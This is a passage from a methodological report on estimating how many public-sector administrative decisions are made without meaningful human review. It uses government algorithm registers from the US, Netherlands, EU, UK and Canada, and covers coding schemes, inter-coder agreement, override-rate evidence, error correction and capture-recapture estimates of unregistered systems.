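| Fail-safe | No question | Whether there is one that minimises the risk of significant harm |
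| Dates | Start of project, development, implementation and retirement | Start of operation or of the pilot |
| Retired uses | Stay in the inventory, marked as no longer in use | Appear once more, after which agencies may drop them |

The word "can" in the 2024 question about human involvement covers a system that decides one case in a thousand alone as well as one that decides them all, so a "yes" would show only that the unreviewed fraction might be above zero. Still, multiple-choice answers are easier to code than the Dutch free text, and repeating the question every year would have shown which systems' answers changed. The 2025 inventory has no answer to compare with the one from 2024.

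None of the 2025 questions replaces it. An appeal comes after the decision, and a fail-safe might be either an official who checks each case or a switch that turns the system off.

The new rule on retired uses makes trends harder to measure. Under the 2024 rule, one inventory would eventually have held the history of every system agencies had ever listed. Now a researcher has to save each year's file and link the files together. Linking them is difficult because agencies may delete the column of identification numbers from the public version, and the name of a use can change from year to year.

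The agencies' answers are uneven. Some years ago, the federal auditor GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 agencies add required information and make their data follow the guidance. More recently, the Treasury's tax inspector general examined five deployed high-impact uses at the IRS and found no documented impact assessment for two of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Five is a small sample from an inventory of 225, but high-impact uses should have the best documentation.

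An annual list also goes out of date quickly. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI published 50 uses in January 2026 and that its chief AI officer mentioned 139 approved uses later that year. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the FBI concealed anything, because approved uses may not be running yet and the FBI says the unlisted uses will be in the next inventory.

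### The EU database

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system registers it. *Article 49* (European Commission) then requires a public authority to register itself, select the system from the database and register its own use before that use begins. Other users may register voluntarily. This structure is better for counting than the Dutch register's, because 50 municipalities with the same program would appear as one system with 50 registered uses.

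The public authority enters little else. *Database registration*, a compliance guide, lists the authority's identity and contact details, the system, and summaries of the authority's fundamental rights and data protection assessments. The Act requires the full fundamental rights assessment to cover how often the authority intends to use the system and how people will oversee it, which is close to the information needed for an estimate. Whoever writes the summary decides whether to include those details.

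Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even there, the public authority doesn't have to enter the assessment summaries. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. An estimate based on the public section would therefore leave out visa and asylum decisions, and their absence wouldn't be evidence that officials make them without AI.

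It is unclear when public bodies must start registering. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, policing and migration. But the postponement doesn't mention Section 5, which contains the registration rules, according to the chapter list beside the European Commission's *Annex 8*.

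On a literal reading, the duty has applied since August 2026, but there is almost nothing to register until Section 1's rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. The sensible reading is that public bodies must register new systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the position of public authorities as unclear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) presents the December 2027 date with more certainty and advises companies not to count on another extension.

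For a trend, the 2030 deadline is the one to remember, because a surge of entries that summer would mostly be old automation.

The Omnibus also shortened the entry for systems that suppliers consider exempt from the high-risk category. *Database registration* gives the example of a program that allocates tasks to employees. Its supplier argues that the program only suggests tasks and makes no final decisions. The supplier must still register it and state which exemption applies, but no longer has to summarise the grounds, which would often have concerned whether a person or the system decides.

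### Missing fields and empty fields

Das and Guha compared what information the registers have fields for and how much of it agencies fill in. They searched for national registers in June and July 2026, left out lists by single cities or agencies, and added collections that span several countries. To compare the 8,368 records, they mapped each register's fields onto 23 shared ones, such as responsible organisation, technology, data and legal basis.

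The mapping loses detail that an estimate needs. It puts "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" into one field for human involvement, although the original wording is still in the data. These are three different facts, since an official may be able to intervene without ever doing so. A filled-in field in the harmonised data therefore shows only that an agency answered some question about human involvement.

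Structural omissions affect every record in a register, while reporting omissions affect only some. Averaging the records that do include the information will overstate how thorough human review is if agencies with thorough review are more willing to describe it.

The US inventory included 21 of the 23 shared fields, and agencies had completed 54.9% of them on average. The registers of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore reached 100%, but Argentina's has only five of the fields and Singapore's eight. As a rough illustration, multiplying fields by completion rate gives about 11.5 filled fields in a typical US record, more than twice Argentina's five, so the US inventory is more informative despite having the lowest completion rate. Singapore's register is also a portfolio of technology on offer, so a complete record there may describe a system that no public body uses.

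Some fields in the US inventory are legitimately blank. OMB requires an answer to the appeal question only for deployed high-impact uses. In a hypothetical inventory of 1,000 uses, of which 50 are deployed and high-impact, that field would be filled in for only 5% of records even if every agency complied fully. Such blanks fit neither kind of omission, because the field exists but most agencies had no reason to complete it. Das and Guha calculated completion over "eligible" records, which may correct for this, though they also give the appeal field as an example of low completion. The 54.9% is therefore more reliable as a description of the file than as a measure of agencies' compliance.

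Their count of missing fields also needs checking. They found a field for appeals only in the US inventory, but the British template has one too, and the benefits department DWP filled it in for both records discussed earlier. They also put completion in Britain at 99.6% or higher, although DWP withheld 17 fields in one record. They probably worked from the repository's searchable summary, not the full records. Anyone who used their table to choose which countries to examine would overlook Britain, one of the better sources.

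### Why the totals don't add up to anything

Registers also differ in the share of listed systems that are running, which matters because a system in development makes no decisions. Das and Guha found that, of all records with a known stage, 49.5% were operational, 26.9% in development, 16.6% pilots and 6.5% retired. The operational share was 91% in the Netherlands and 97.5% in Mexico, while 65.5% of Colombia's systems and 44.6% of those in the US inventory were still in development.

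Including systems in development is enough to undermine a ranking of the registers by size. Das and Guha had 3,611 American records and 1,507 Dutch ones, which makes the US list about 2.4 times as long. Removing the American systems in development leaves about 2,000, including pilots and retired uses, against some 1,370 operational Dutch ones. The ratio falls below 1.5, even without accounting for differences in what the systems do.

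The listed systems also differ in what they do. NASA contributed 14.6% of the US records, or about 530, and few of those can involve anyone's benefits or fines. The Dutch list includes secure-email programs and counts shared software once for each organisation. It also accepts simple rule-based algorithms, which the American rules exclude. Norway's overview is a catalogue of projects without published definitions of its fields, as Peljto and colleagues note, so an outsider can't be sure what an entry represents.

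| Source | Duty | Simple rule-based software | Information on human review | Decision volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Voluntary | Included | Optional text | No field |
| UK standard | Central government | Unclear, since "complex" is undefined | Text | A field for scale of use, which departments can withhold |
| Canadian AIAs | Automated decision systems, with exemptions | Exempt if it only calculates or applies a clear criterion | Tick boxes and text | No question in the version examined |
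| Canadian AI Register | Compiled centrally | AI only | Occasional mentions in descriptions | No field |
| US inventory | Civilian agencies | Excluded | One question in 2024, none in 2025 | No field |
| EU database | Public bodies, probably from December 2027 | Doubtful | Possibly in an assessment summary | No field |

Adding the lists together can also count the same system more than once, because it can appear in both a national register and an international collection. Das and Guha treat their total as a number of records, not systems.

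A shared questionnaire also doesn't make two lists comparable. Chile and Colombia have the most similar fields of any pair, with an overlap of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet their mixes of systems in operation, in development and retired differ by 0.711, on a scale where 1 means nothing in common. Registers that opened within two years of each other were hardly more alike than the rest, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to settle on a common form. Das and Guha make a good proposal for a shared core of fields with optional modules, including one for human involvement, but it has no module for decision volume.

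### Comparisons that still work

Registers can show what governments are able to disclose. American agencies have answered a question about decisions made without human involvement, and some British departments publish how often they use a tool. This weakens any claim that such fields would be impractical in the Dutch register. French records have a field for external evaluations, which is rare elsewhere and could lead researchers to evidence the agency didn't write itself.

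An estimator can also use a record in one country to decide where to look in another. Canada's electronic travel authorization approves some applicants automatically and has no AIA. Other countries issue similar permits, and an estimator who finds no record of a country's permit system should ask its immigration ministry before entering a zero.

The most useful comparisons are narrow. For visitor visas, the British tool only sorts applications by complexity, while the Canadian system can find an applicant eligible before an officer makes the final decision. On paper, neither government issues these visas without human review, but Canada automates more of the work before the officer opens the file. This conclusion doesn't depend on totals, so it would hold even if both registers were missing half their systems.

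## Coding human review from what agencies write

Most registers describe human involvement in free text, but the formula for the unreviewed share needs a number. That number usually comes from coding, in which readers follow written rules (a codebook) to assign each record to one of a few categories. Careful coding can establish what agencies claim about human review, but finding out whether officials really examine the cases requires evidence from outside the register.

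### A codebook with five categories

A coder first sets aside records of systems that play no part in administrative decisions, such as secure-email programs, and then gives every other record one of five codes.

| Code | When to use it | Fraction unreviewed (a) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Results take effect before any official has examined the case | 1 |
| Exceptions only | The system settles some cases and officials examine the others | Between 0 and 1 |
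| Review of every case | An official examines each case and can change the result before it takes effect | 0, if the claim is true |
| Selection of cases only | The system picks or ranks cases, and any decision comes later | None of its own |
| Unclear | The text is missing, vague or contradictory | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The words "can" and "could" probably cause the most trouble, because they describe a power that staff may never use. Such a power doesn't count as human review, nor do monitoring, spot checks or objections after the decision. The coder should read the whole record, because the description and the technical text may conflict, as they do in SVB's record on fines. If the coder can't resolve a conflict, they mark the record "unclear". Copying the deciding sentence into a separate column lets other people check the code.

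The four entries below are invented.

| Invented entry | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits: "The system checks the address and issues the permit at once. Staff monitor the system and can correct errors." | No review | Nobody examines an application before the permit takes effect |
| Energy allowance: "The system grants complete applications. An employee decides on applications with missing income data." | Exceptions only | Officials see only the incomplete applications, and their number is unknown |
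| Restaurant inspections: "The system ranks restaurants by risk. An inspector visits and decides whether to impose a fine." | Selection of cases only | The inspector decides after the visit |
| Disabled parking cards: "The algorithm supports our advisers. An employee always remains responsible for the decision." | Unclear | An employee can be responsible for a decision without having read the file |

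The agency doesn't say that an adviser reads the medical report before deciding on a parking card. If it did, "review of every case" would be the right code. Many readers would code the parking cards as reviewed anyway, because the wording is reassuring.

Dropping the unclear records could bias the estimate, because agencies that describe their review process vaguely may well review less than those that describe it clearly. Suppose that 20 of 80 systems make at least some decisions without human review, 30 have review of every case and 30 are unclear. Without the unclear records, the share of systems with unreviewed decisions is 40%. The true share could be anything from 25% to 63%, depending on how many of the 30 unclear systems make unreviewed decisions.

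### Checking that coders agree

Someone who codes alone can apply a rule differently in March than in January without noticing. Double coding, in which two people code the same records independently and then compare their answers, reduces this risk.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of records to which both gave the same code. It can be misleadingly high when one category is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

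κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each kept their own totals for each code but assigned the codes to records at random. In an invented example, two coders each label 10 of 100 records "no review" and 90 "other", which covers all the remaining codes. They both label the same five records "no review" and the same 85 "other", so they agree on 90% of records. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, half the records that each coder labelled "no review" were labelled "other" by the second coder.

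Researchers often look for a kappa of at least 0.6 or 0.8, though these cutoffs are only conventions. A low value may mean that the codebook is imprecise, in which case the coders should clarify the rule and recode everything. It may also mean that the records are too vague to code consistently, and that the coders should mark more of them "unclear".

Das and colleagues did not calculate a score for agreement between coders in their study of Canada's AI Register, following guidelines for interpretive research in their field. That suits a study of how a register presents AI. Estimates compared over several years need the score, because otherwise a change of coder could be mistaken for a change in how much human review agencies report.

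Agencies also classify their own work inconsistently. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, covers a questionnaire about that administration's tools for selecting cases. One question was how staff had arrived at the criteria. When a team of experts from several disciplines had set them, some parts of the organisation apparently called this "general experience" and others a scientific or legal basis. Double coding would not catch this, because the inconsistency arises before the coders see the answers.

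### Language models as coders

A language model can code every record in every snapshot of a register far faster than people can. For each record, it receives the codebook and the record's full text, and must return a code and the sentence that supports it. People then code a random sample by hand. They shouldn't see the model's answers first, since they might just agree with them.

The sample provides a correction as well as a check. Suppose a model codes 1,000 records and labels 200 of them "no review".

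1. People check 100 of the 200 and confirm 90, which suggests that about 180 of the 200 are right.
2. They check 100 of the other 800 and find five "no review" records that the model missed, which suggests about 40 in all.
3. The corrected total is 220 records, or 22% instead of 20%. The model found 180 of the 220, about 82%.

The estimate of 40 missed records is the least reliable figure because it rests on only five found in a sample of 100. That result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, or between 16 and 90 records. Most of the checking should therefore go into the records the model did not label "no review".

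One version of the model should code all the snapshots. If a newer version is stricter about phrases such as "staff can correct errors", the series will jump in the year of the switch, so anyone who changes models has to recode the old snapshots too. The human-coded sample tests only whether the model reads a text as people do, and both will be wrong if the agency's description is wrong.

### When review is only nominal

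Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, held group interviews with 11 Dutch public service organisations that use algorithms to select cases. Nearly all of them called human intervention a given. But one interviewee admitted that it can amount to initialling a form and still doing what the computer decides. Another said that staff get no explanation of what the system has done, and that the process falls just short of what the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) asks for. The researchers didn't study the tools in use, so the interviews can't show how common this is, though public servants have little reason to invent such a problem.

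The tax administration (Belastingdienst) told the AP that more than three quarters of its selection tools involve human intervention and almost 15% involve none. The AP replied that the tax administration still had to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. In its response, the tax administration described the concern as intervention that was not always meaningful, or that it could not yet substantiate. "More than three quarters" is therefore closer to a maximum than to an estimate of the share of tools with meaningful human review.

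The AP published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that intervention shouldn't be merely symbolic and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The consultation draft of that March, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), goes through the conditions in detail:

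- Officials should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and a person whose home address is protected may have an empty address field.
- They need enough time. The AP gives no minimum number of seconds, because that depends on the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign.
- They must be free to reject the result in practice as well as on paper.
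- The screen shouldn't push them towards an answer. A red risk score, or the label "potential fraudster" at the top of a file, can influence everything the official reads afterwards.
- Checking a finished result tends to be less meaningful than taking part earlier, although a thorough analysis at the end can still be enough.

The AP stresses that this is not a checklist, so a coder can't use it to pass or fail a record, but can use it to grade how much an agency has disclosed. A record that states "An official makes the final decision" without supporting detail deserves the least confidence. One that describes what the official reads, and whether the official sees the score first, deserves more, and one with measured results deserves the most. Recording this grade in a second column would separate the DWP record on benefit advances from the many records that only mention a responsible employee.

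One of the AP's conditions is that officials understand how the algorithm reaches its results, but some of the organisations that Drouen and colleagues interviewed hide the decision tree from staff so that they judge the file without prejudice, much as DWP hides its risk rating. A coder therefore shouldn't treat a lack of this understanding as a sign of nominal review.

The data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS, 2025) warned that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, but some of the field evidence is more encouraging.

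### How often officials override the system

The best-designed study is the first randomised field trial of giving judges risk scores, run in American courts with a sample of 1,891. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) covers it in a review of research on such scores. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates risks such as a defendant missing a court date. Judges who received its recommendation followed it 70% of the time. They wrongly predicted who would reoffend at a rate not significantly different from that of judges who decided without it.

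The 70% includes many decisions in which the judge would have reached the same result without seeing the recommendation, so it is not the share of decisions that the tool made. Other studies in the review also found frequent overrides, and one found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time. In a laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, although they note that it comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers few tools.

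This counts against the assumption that officials always approve what a computer recommends. But judges, unlike benefits employees with daily targets, are independent, and overruling other people's recommendations is a normal part of their job.

Spanish police can overrule VioGén, a program that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, but they accept its score about 95% of the time, officials said in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. It also predates the major overhaul of the system that Spain announced in January 2025, which was reported in The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

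The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how closely officers checked VioGén's scores, but some of those scores were wrong. A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed, and VioGén had scored 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. An attentive officer might not have raised those scores, because some of the killings may have been impossible to foresee.

The clearest account of why officials don't override algorithms comes from Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. According to research cited in the AP draft, staff were warned in their handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Employees then rarely went against the algorithm, though a register entry could truthfully have described them as able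 to correct the result.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 cases in American child protection. Teams deciding which families to investigate could consult an algorithm for some families, chosen at random. Access to the algorithm reduced children's later hospital admissions for conditions associated with maltreatment, without raising the overall rate of investigation. This is strong evidence that such a tool can help workers. But the experiment compared workers with and without the tool, so the better outcomes don't show how often workers corrected it.

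Researchers shouldn't use any of these percentages as a value for *a*. A 5% override rate is compatible with an unreviewed fraction of 0, if officials read every file and agreed with 95% of the recommendations, and with one of 0.95, if they read only the files where they overrode the recommendation.

### Correcting for wrong codes

If an estimator knows how often the codes are wrong, a standard formula corrects the total. It needs a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a system makes decisions without human review. Sensitivity is the proportion of systems without review that get coded that way. Specificity is the proportion of systems with review that get coded as having it. The observed share then has two parts:

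observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the systems without review that the coding found, and the second is the reviewed systems that it mislabelled. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the observed share is 20%, sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95. The true share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. Of 1,000 systems, about 231 would have no review. The coding would correctly identify 162 of them and wrongly include 38 others, giving the observed total of 200.

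Suppose legal pressure leads more agencies to claim human review without changing how they work, and sensitivity falls to 0.50. The coding now correctly identifies only 115 of the 231 systems without review and still wrongly includes 38 others, so the observed share drops to about 15%. An estimator who kept using 0.70 for sensitivity would calculate a true share of 16% and wrongly report a fall of seven percentage points.

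| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True share of systems without review | 23% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Observed share | 20% | 15% |
| "Corrected" share, still using 0.70 | 23% | 16% |

Such pressure is realistic because, under the SCHUFA ruling, a decision can count as automated even though a person signs it. In a letter published by Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch government noted that the AP had applied the ruling to Dutch practice and stressed the importance of meaningful human intervention. An agency's lawyers may well ask for a firmer statement about human review in the register. Some agencies will also introduce real review, which would lower the true share of decisions made without it. A coder who has only the register text can't tell the two responses apart.

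Sensitivity depends on whether agencies admit the lack of review and on whether coders recognise the admission. If 78% of agencies without review admit it and coders recognise 90% of the admissions, sensitivity is about 0.70. If only 56% admit it, sensitivity falls to about 0.50, but rechecking the coders wouldn't reveal the drop because they perform as well as before. When a language model does the coding, a human-checked sample likewise measures only how often the model recognises admissions.

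The formula is also sensitive to the assumed error rates. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimated true share in the first example would be 17%, not 23%. If the observed share is lower than the false alarm rate, the result is negative, so at least one assumed error rate must be wrong. The formula corrects the share of systems, not the share of decisions.

Estimating sensitivity properly requires auditing how a random sample of systems actually works. If auditors found 20 systems without review and coders had labelled 14 of them correctly, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.70. With so few systems, though, the plausible range would be about 0.48 to 0.85, which would put the true share between 19% and 35%. An audit of this size couldn't reliably detect a fall in sensitivity to 0.50.

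### Data that would test a claim of review

Several kinds of internal data could help auditors decide whether officials examine their cases. The AP draft recommends tracking how often officials reject the algorithm's result, as a starting point for further investigation. *Human review*, part of the British ICO's audit toolkit, recommends logging overrides and the reviewer's reasons for them. Both regulators also suggest mystery shopping, in which the organisation plants misleading data or results to see whether officials notice.

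| Data | What would support the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officials change results, especially where the system is known to be weak | A very accurate system also produces few overrides |
| Seconds per case | Officials have time to open and read the file | A file can be open on the screen without anyone reading it |
| Planted errors | Officials catch most of them | Staff who expect a test may be unusually careful |
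| Cases decided without the system's result | Officials disagree with the system about as often as they override it | The test takes extra staff time |

The best way to interpret an override rate is probably to have officials decide some cases without seeing the system's recommendation. In a hypothetical example, officials disagree with the recommendation in 12% of cases when they can't see it, but override it in only 2% of cases in their normal work. They probably accept a result they wouldn't have reached themselves in at least 10% of cases. If they disagreed in only 2% of cases when deciding alone, the same override rate wouldn't suggest that they were deferring to the system.

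Time per case is easier to collect, because many case-handling systems record when an official opens and closes a file. An official who settles 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. But if 30 difficult cases take ten minutes each, the other 370 get about 29 seconds each. "Exceptions only" could then be a more accurate code than "review of every case", depending on how much there is to read.

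Collecting these data can change the behaviour they measure. The AP warns that monitoring may make officials less willing to question an algorithm, and in the Polish job centres officials were discouraged partly because their corrections were logged. An agency that wants to use its override rate as evidence of review should therefore tell staff that they will not be punished for disagreeing with the system.

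## Estimating how many systems are missing

Even if every system in a register were coded correctly for human review, the data would still omit systems that agencies hadn't registered. To estimate how many others exist, a researcher needs a second source, such as an audit, an agency's own inventory or a list compiled by someone else. The simplest check is to count how many systems in the second source also appear in the register. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many systems are on neither.

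### Audits and internal inventories

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch central government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, although Dutch senators later cited it as the figure for high-risk systems.

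*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the full report by the court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch), divides the 433 systems into 120 in use, 167 ongoing experiments, 141 that had ended and five of unknown status. Coverage, as defined here, concerns only systems in use. The register held 22 of the 433, so coverage was 18% (22 out of 120) if all 22 were in use, and lower if some were experiments.

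The auditors also noted that organisations didn't have to register every system. About two-thirds of the systems were mainly for internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and leaving those out has little effect on an estimate of unreviewed decisions. The police and the employee insurance agency UWV ran 33 of the 120 systems in use, so coverage depends heavily on what those two organisations register.

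Looking only at high-risk systems means relying on the agencies' own risk labels, so it may not be a better test. Agencies classed 30 of the systems in use or on trial as high-risk. Three organisations that had AI for comparing fingerprints put it in three different risk categories. They may have used it for different purposes, but the Algemene Rekenkamer points out that a lower category means fewer legal requirements.

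The total of 433 is probably too low as well. The organisations listed their own systems, and the auditors did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. Organisations had bought 29% of the systems in use or on trial from outside companies, and one organisation worried that it might acquire AI without knowing, because suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary software. The audit also left out military and national security systems and simple rule-based programs, so it cannot show how many programs for automatic fines or allowances are missing from the register.

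Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) compares 286 registered impactful algorithms with an assumed total of 16,000 to get its figure of 2%. The 16,000 is 1,600 public bodies multiplied by ten algorithms each, an average suggested by the developers of a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. The developers put the number at about five for small municipalities, about 20 for larger ones and 20 to 30 for some agencies that deliver services. These are expert guesses, and the total includes algorithms still in development.

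Some agencies have since done their own counts. In August 2025 the economic affairs minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer about ten organisations, four of which gave enough detail to be compared with the register.

| Organisation | Algorithms found | Published | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining damage institute (IMG) | 6, all impactful | 4 | 67% |
| National Coordinator Groningen (NCG) | 4, all impactful | 1 | 25% |
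| Enterprise agency (RVO) | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| Competition authority (ACM) | About 50, none high-risk or impactful | 2 | 4% |

Averaging these percentages would make little sense, because the inventories had different scopes. ACM has the lowest coverage, but its gaps may matter least, since it classes none of its algorithms as impactful. The number of published algorithms can also be uncertain. The letter says RVO has 10 algorithms in the register in one place and 13 in another.

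The letter also casts doubt on Open State's average of ten. Five of the ten organisations reported no high-risk or impactful algorithms. Even if every algorithm that RVO hadn't published were impactful, the ten would average only about five. The ten organisations are not a random sample, and some hadn't finished their inventories, so the real average could still be higher. But an average of five would still put coverage below 4%.

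Inventories can also miss tools that agencies don't recognise. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire about automated risk selection to 86 Dutch public service organisations and got 36 complete replies. They then asked the others only whether they used such tools, but 42% of the 86 still didn't answer. Some of the organisations they interviewed were still working out which tools they had.

In the government's June 2026 response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties also concluded from its own conversations with agencies that they may not recognise every risk-selection tool as one. One reason is that risk selection is hard to distinguish from other selection. An unrecognised tool would be missing from both the register and the inventory meant to check it.

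### How capture-recapture works

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals that they can't see all at once. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch 50 fish, and ten of them have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 500.

For registers, n1 is the number of records on the first list, n2 is the number on the second, and m is the number on both. The proportion of the second list that also appears on the first, m ÷ n2, serves as an estimate of the first list's coverage. Dividing n1 by that proportion gives the estimated total, N:

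N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

The method assumes that both lists draw on the same set of systems and that every system appearing on both has been identified. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other.

Das and Guha counted the overlap between several national registers and the AI records in Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW), a collection covering many European countries. They didn't estimate totals from these counts. The last two columns of the table are illustrative calculations. The ranges are rough 95% intervals that allow only for chance variation in the number of matches.

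| Country | National register | PSTW | On both | Estimated total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 | 220–290 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 | 380–880 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,990 | 1,400–6,500 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,100 | 15,000–53,000 |

Norway's two lists have 196 distinct records between them, and the formula implies that about 46 more are on neither, which is believable. The Dutch lists have 1,666 distinct records, and the formula implies that more than 26,000 are missing from both.

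The Dutch overlap suggests that the register's coverage is 9 out of 168, or 5.4%, which is close to the auditors' 5%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the auditors looked only at central government, and did so when the register was less than half its 2026 size.

The formula can fail when a list is very small. Das and Guha also used a second international collection, which had four Mexican records. None matched Mexico's own register, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The same collection had ten American records, one of which matched the federal inventory. This gives an American total of 36,110, but a second match would have halved it.

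### Why the British and Dutch totals are not credible

The two Dutch lists cover different kinds of systems. Das and Guha took only AI records from PSTW, while the Dutch register also includes rule-based programs, which therefore can't appear in both lists. In a hypothetical example, if only 300 of the register's 1,507 records concerned AI and these included all nine matches, the estimate would fall from 28,100 to 5,600.

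The lists also cover systems at different stages. Across all countries, 40.9% of PSTW's records are pilots, whereas 91% of the Dutch register is operational. A pilot listed in PSTW that ended years ago would seem to be missing from the Dutch register, even though it no longer makes decisions. Differences in scope may also help explain why so few tools on Canada's academic register have an AIA.

Missed matches are another problem. Das and Guha used titles, organisation names, web addresses, dates and descriptions to find 490 possible pairs across all the countries, and confirmed 81 of them by hand. They didn't accept ambiguous pairs, which is sensible for showing that two lists overlap but makes a total estimated from the overlap too high. They had no complete set of true matches to test against, so the number they missed is unknown. Translation and different names for the same system could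 easily have hidden some.

When there are few matches, each missed one has a large effect on the estimate. Nine more matches would halve the Dutch estimate to about 14,100, and six more would halve the British estimate to about 1,500. In Norway, nine more matches would only lower the estimate from 242 to 204.

The Dutch total is hard to interpret even if the matching is perfect, because organisations that share a program each register their own use of it. The figure of 28,100 would therefore be an estimate of records, not of different programs. If the 1,507 records described 1,000 different programs and the number of matches stayed the same, the formula would give about 18,700 programs.

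Some systems are also much more likely than others to appear on any list, which can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, suppose a government has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are well known. Each well-known system has an 80% chance of appearing on each of two lists, and each of the other 900 has a 5% chance. Each list will have about 125 systems, with about 66 appearing on both. The formula then gives a total of about 236, less than a quarter of the true number, because many of the same well-known systems appear on both lists.

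The formula overestimates the total when the two lists tend to include different kinds of system. Suppose the 1,000 systems are 500 established services and 500 pilots. Each service has a 40% chance of appearing on the first list and a 2% chance of appearing on the second, and for pilots the chances are reversed. Each list will have about 210 systems, but only about eight will be on both, so the formula will give a total of about 5,500. A similar difference between the lists may have inflated the Dutch total.

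Even in Norway, where the estimate looks most reasonable, there is evidence that systems had unequal chances of being listed. Das and Guha report that 68.8% of PSTW's matched Norwegian records were pilots, compared with 35.3% of the unmatched ones. Assuming that every record had a known stage, these percentages imply that the national catalogue included 33 of PSTW's 39 pilots (85%) but only 15 of its 26 other systems (58%). The numbers are small, but the catalogue seems to cover pilots better than the systems most likely to be making decisions every day, a difference that a single coverage figure of 74% would hide.

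### Lists that copy from each other

Capture-recapture also gives a wrong estimate if one list is a source for the other, as the AIAs were for Canada's AI Register. Suppose a country has 2,000 systems, a register of 400 and 40 published assessments. If the two lists were independent, about eight systems would be on both, and the formula would correctly give 2,000. But if the compilers copied all 40 assessed systems into the register, the overlap would be 40 and the formula would give 400. The researcher would conclude that the register was complete when it was missing four-fifths of the systems.

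Copying might also explain some of Norway's high overlap. If PSTW's compilers took examples from the Norwegian catalogue, or if both relied on the same announcements, the true total is higher than 242. Readers can't tell from the number of matches whether this happened, so they would need to check where each list got its entries before using the estimate.

Auditors could build a much better second list by taking a random sample of public bodies and searching each one for systems from scratch. The proportion of those systems that appeared in the register would be a fair estimate of its coverage, even if agencies had been selective about what they registered. The formula still works if one list is biased, as long as the other is a random sample of the same systems. The Dutch auditors came fairly close to this design, but they chose organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses and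 relied on what those organisations reported.

### Which systems are likely to be missing

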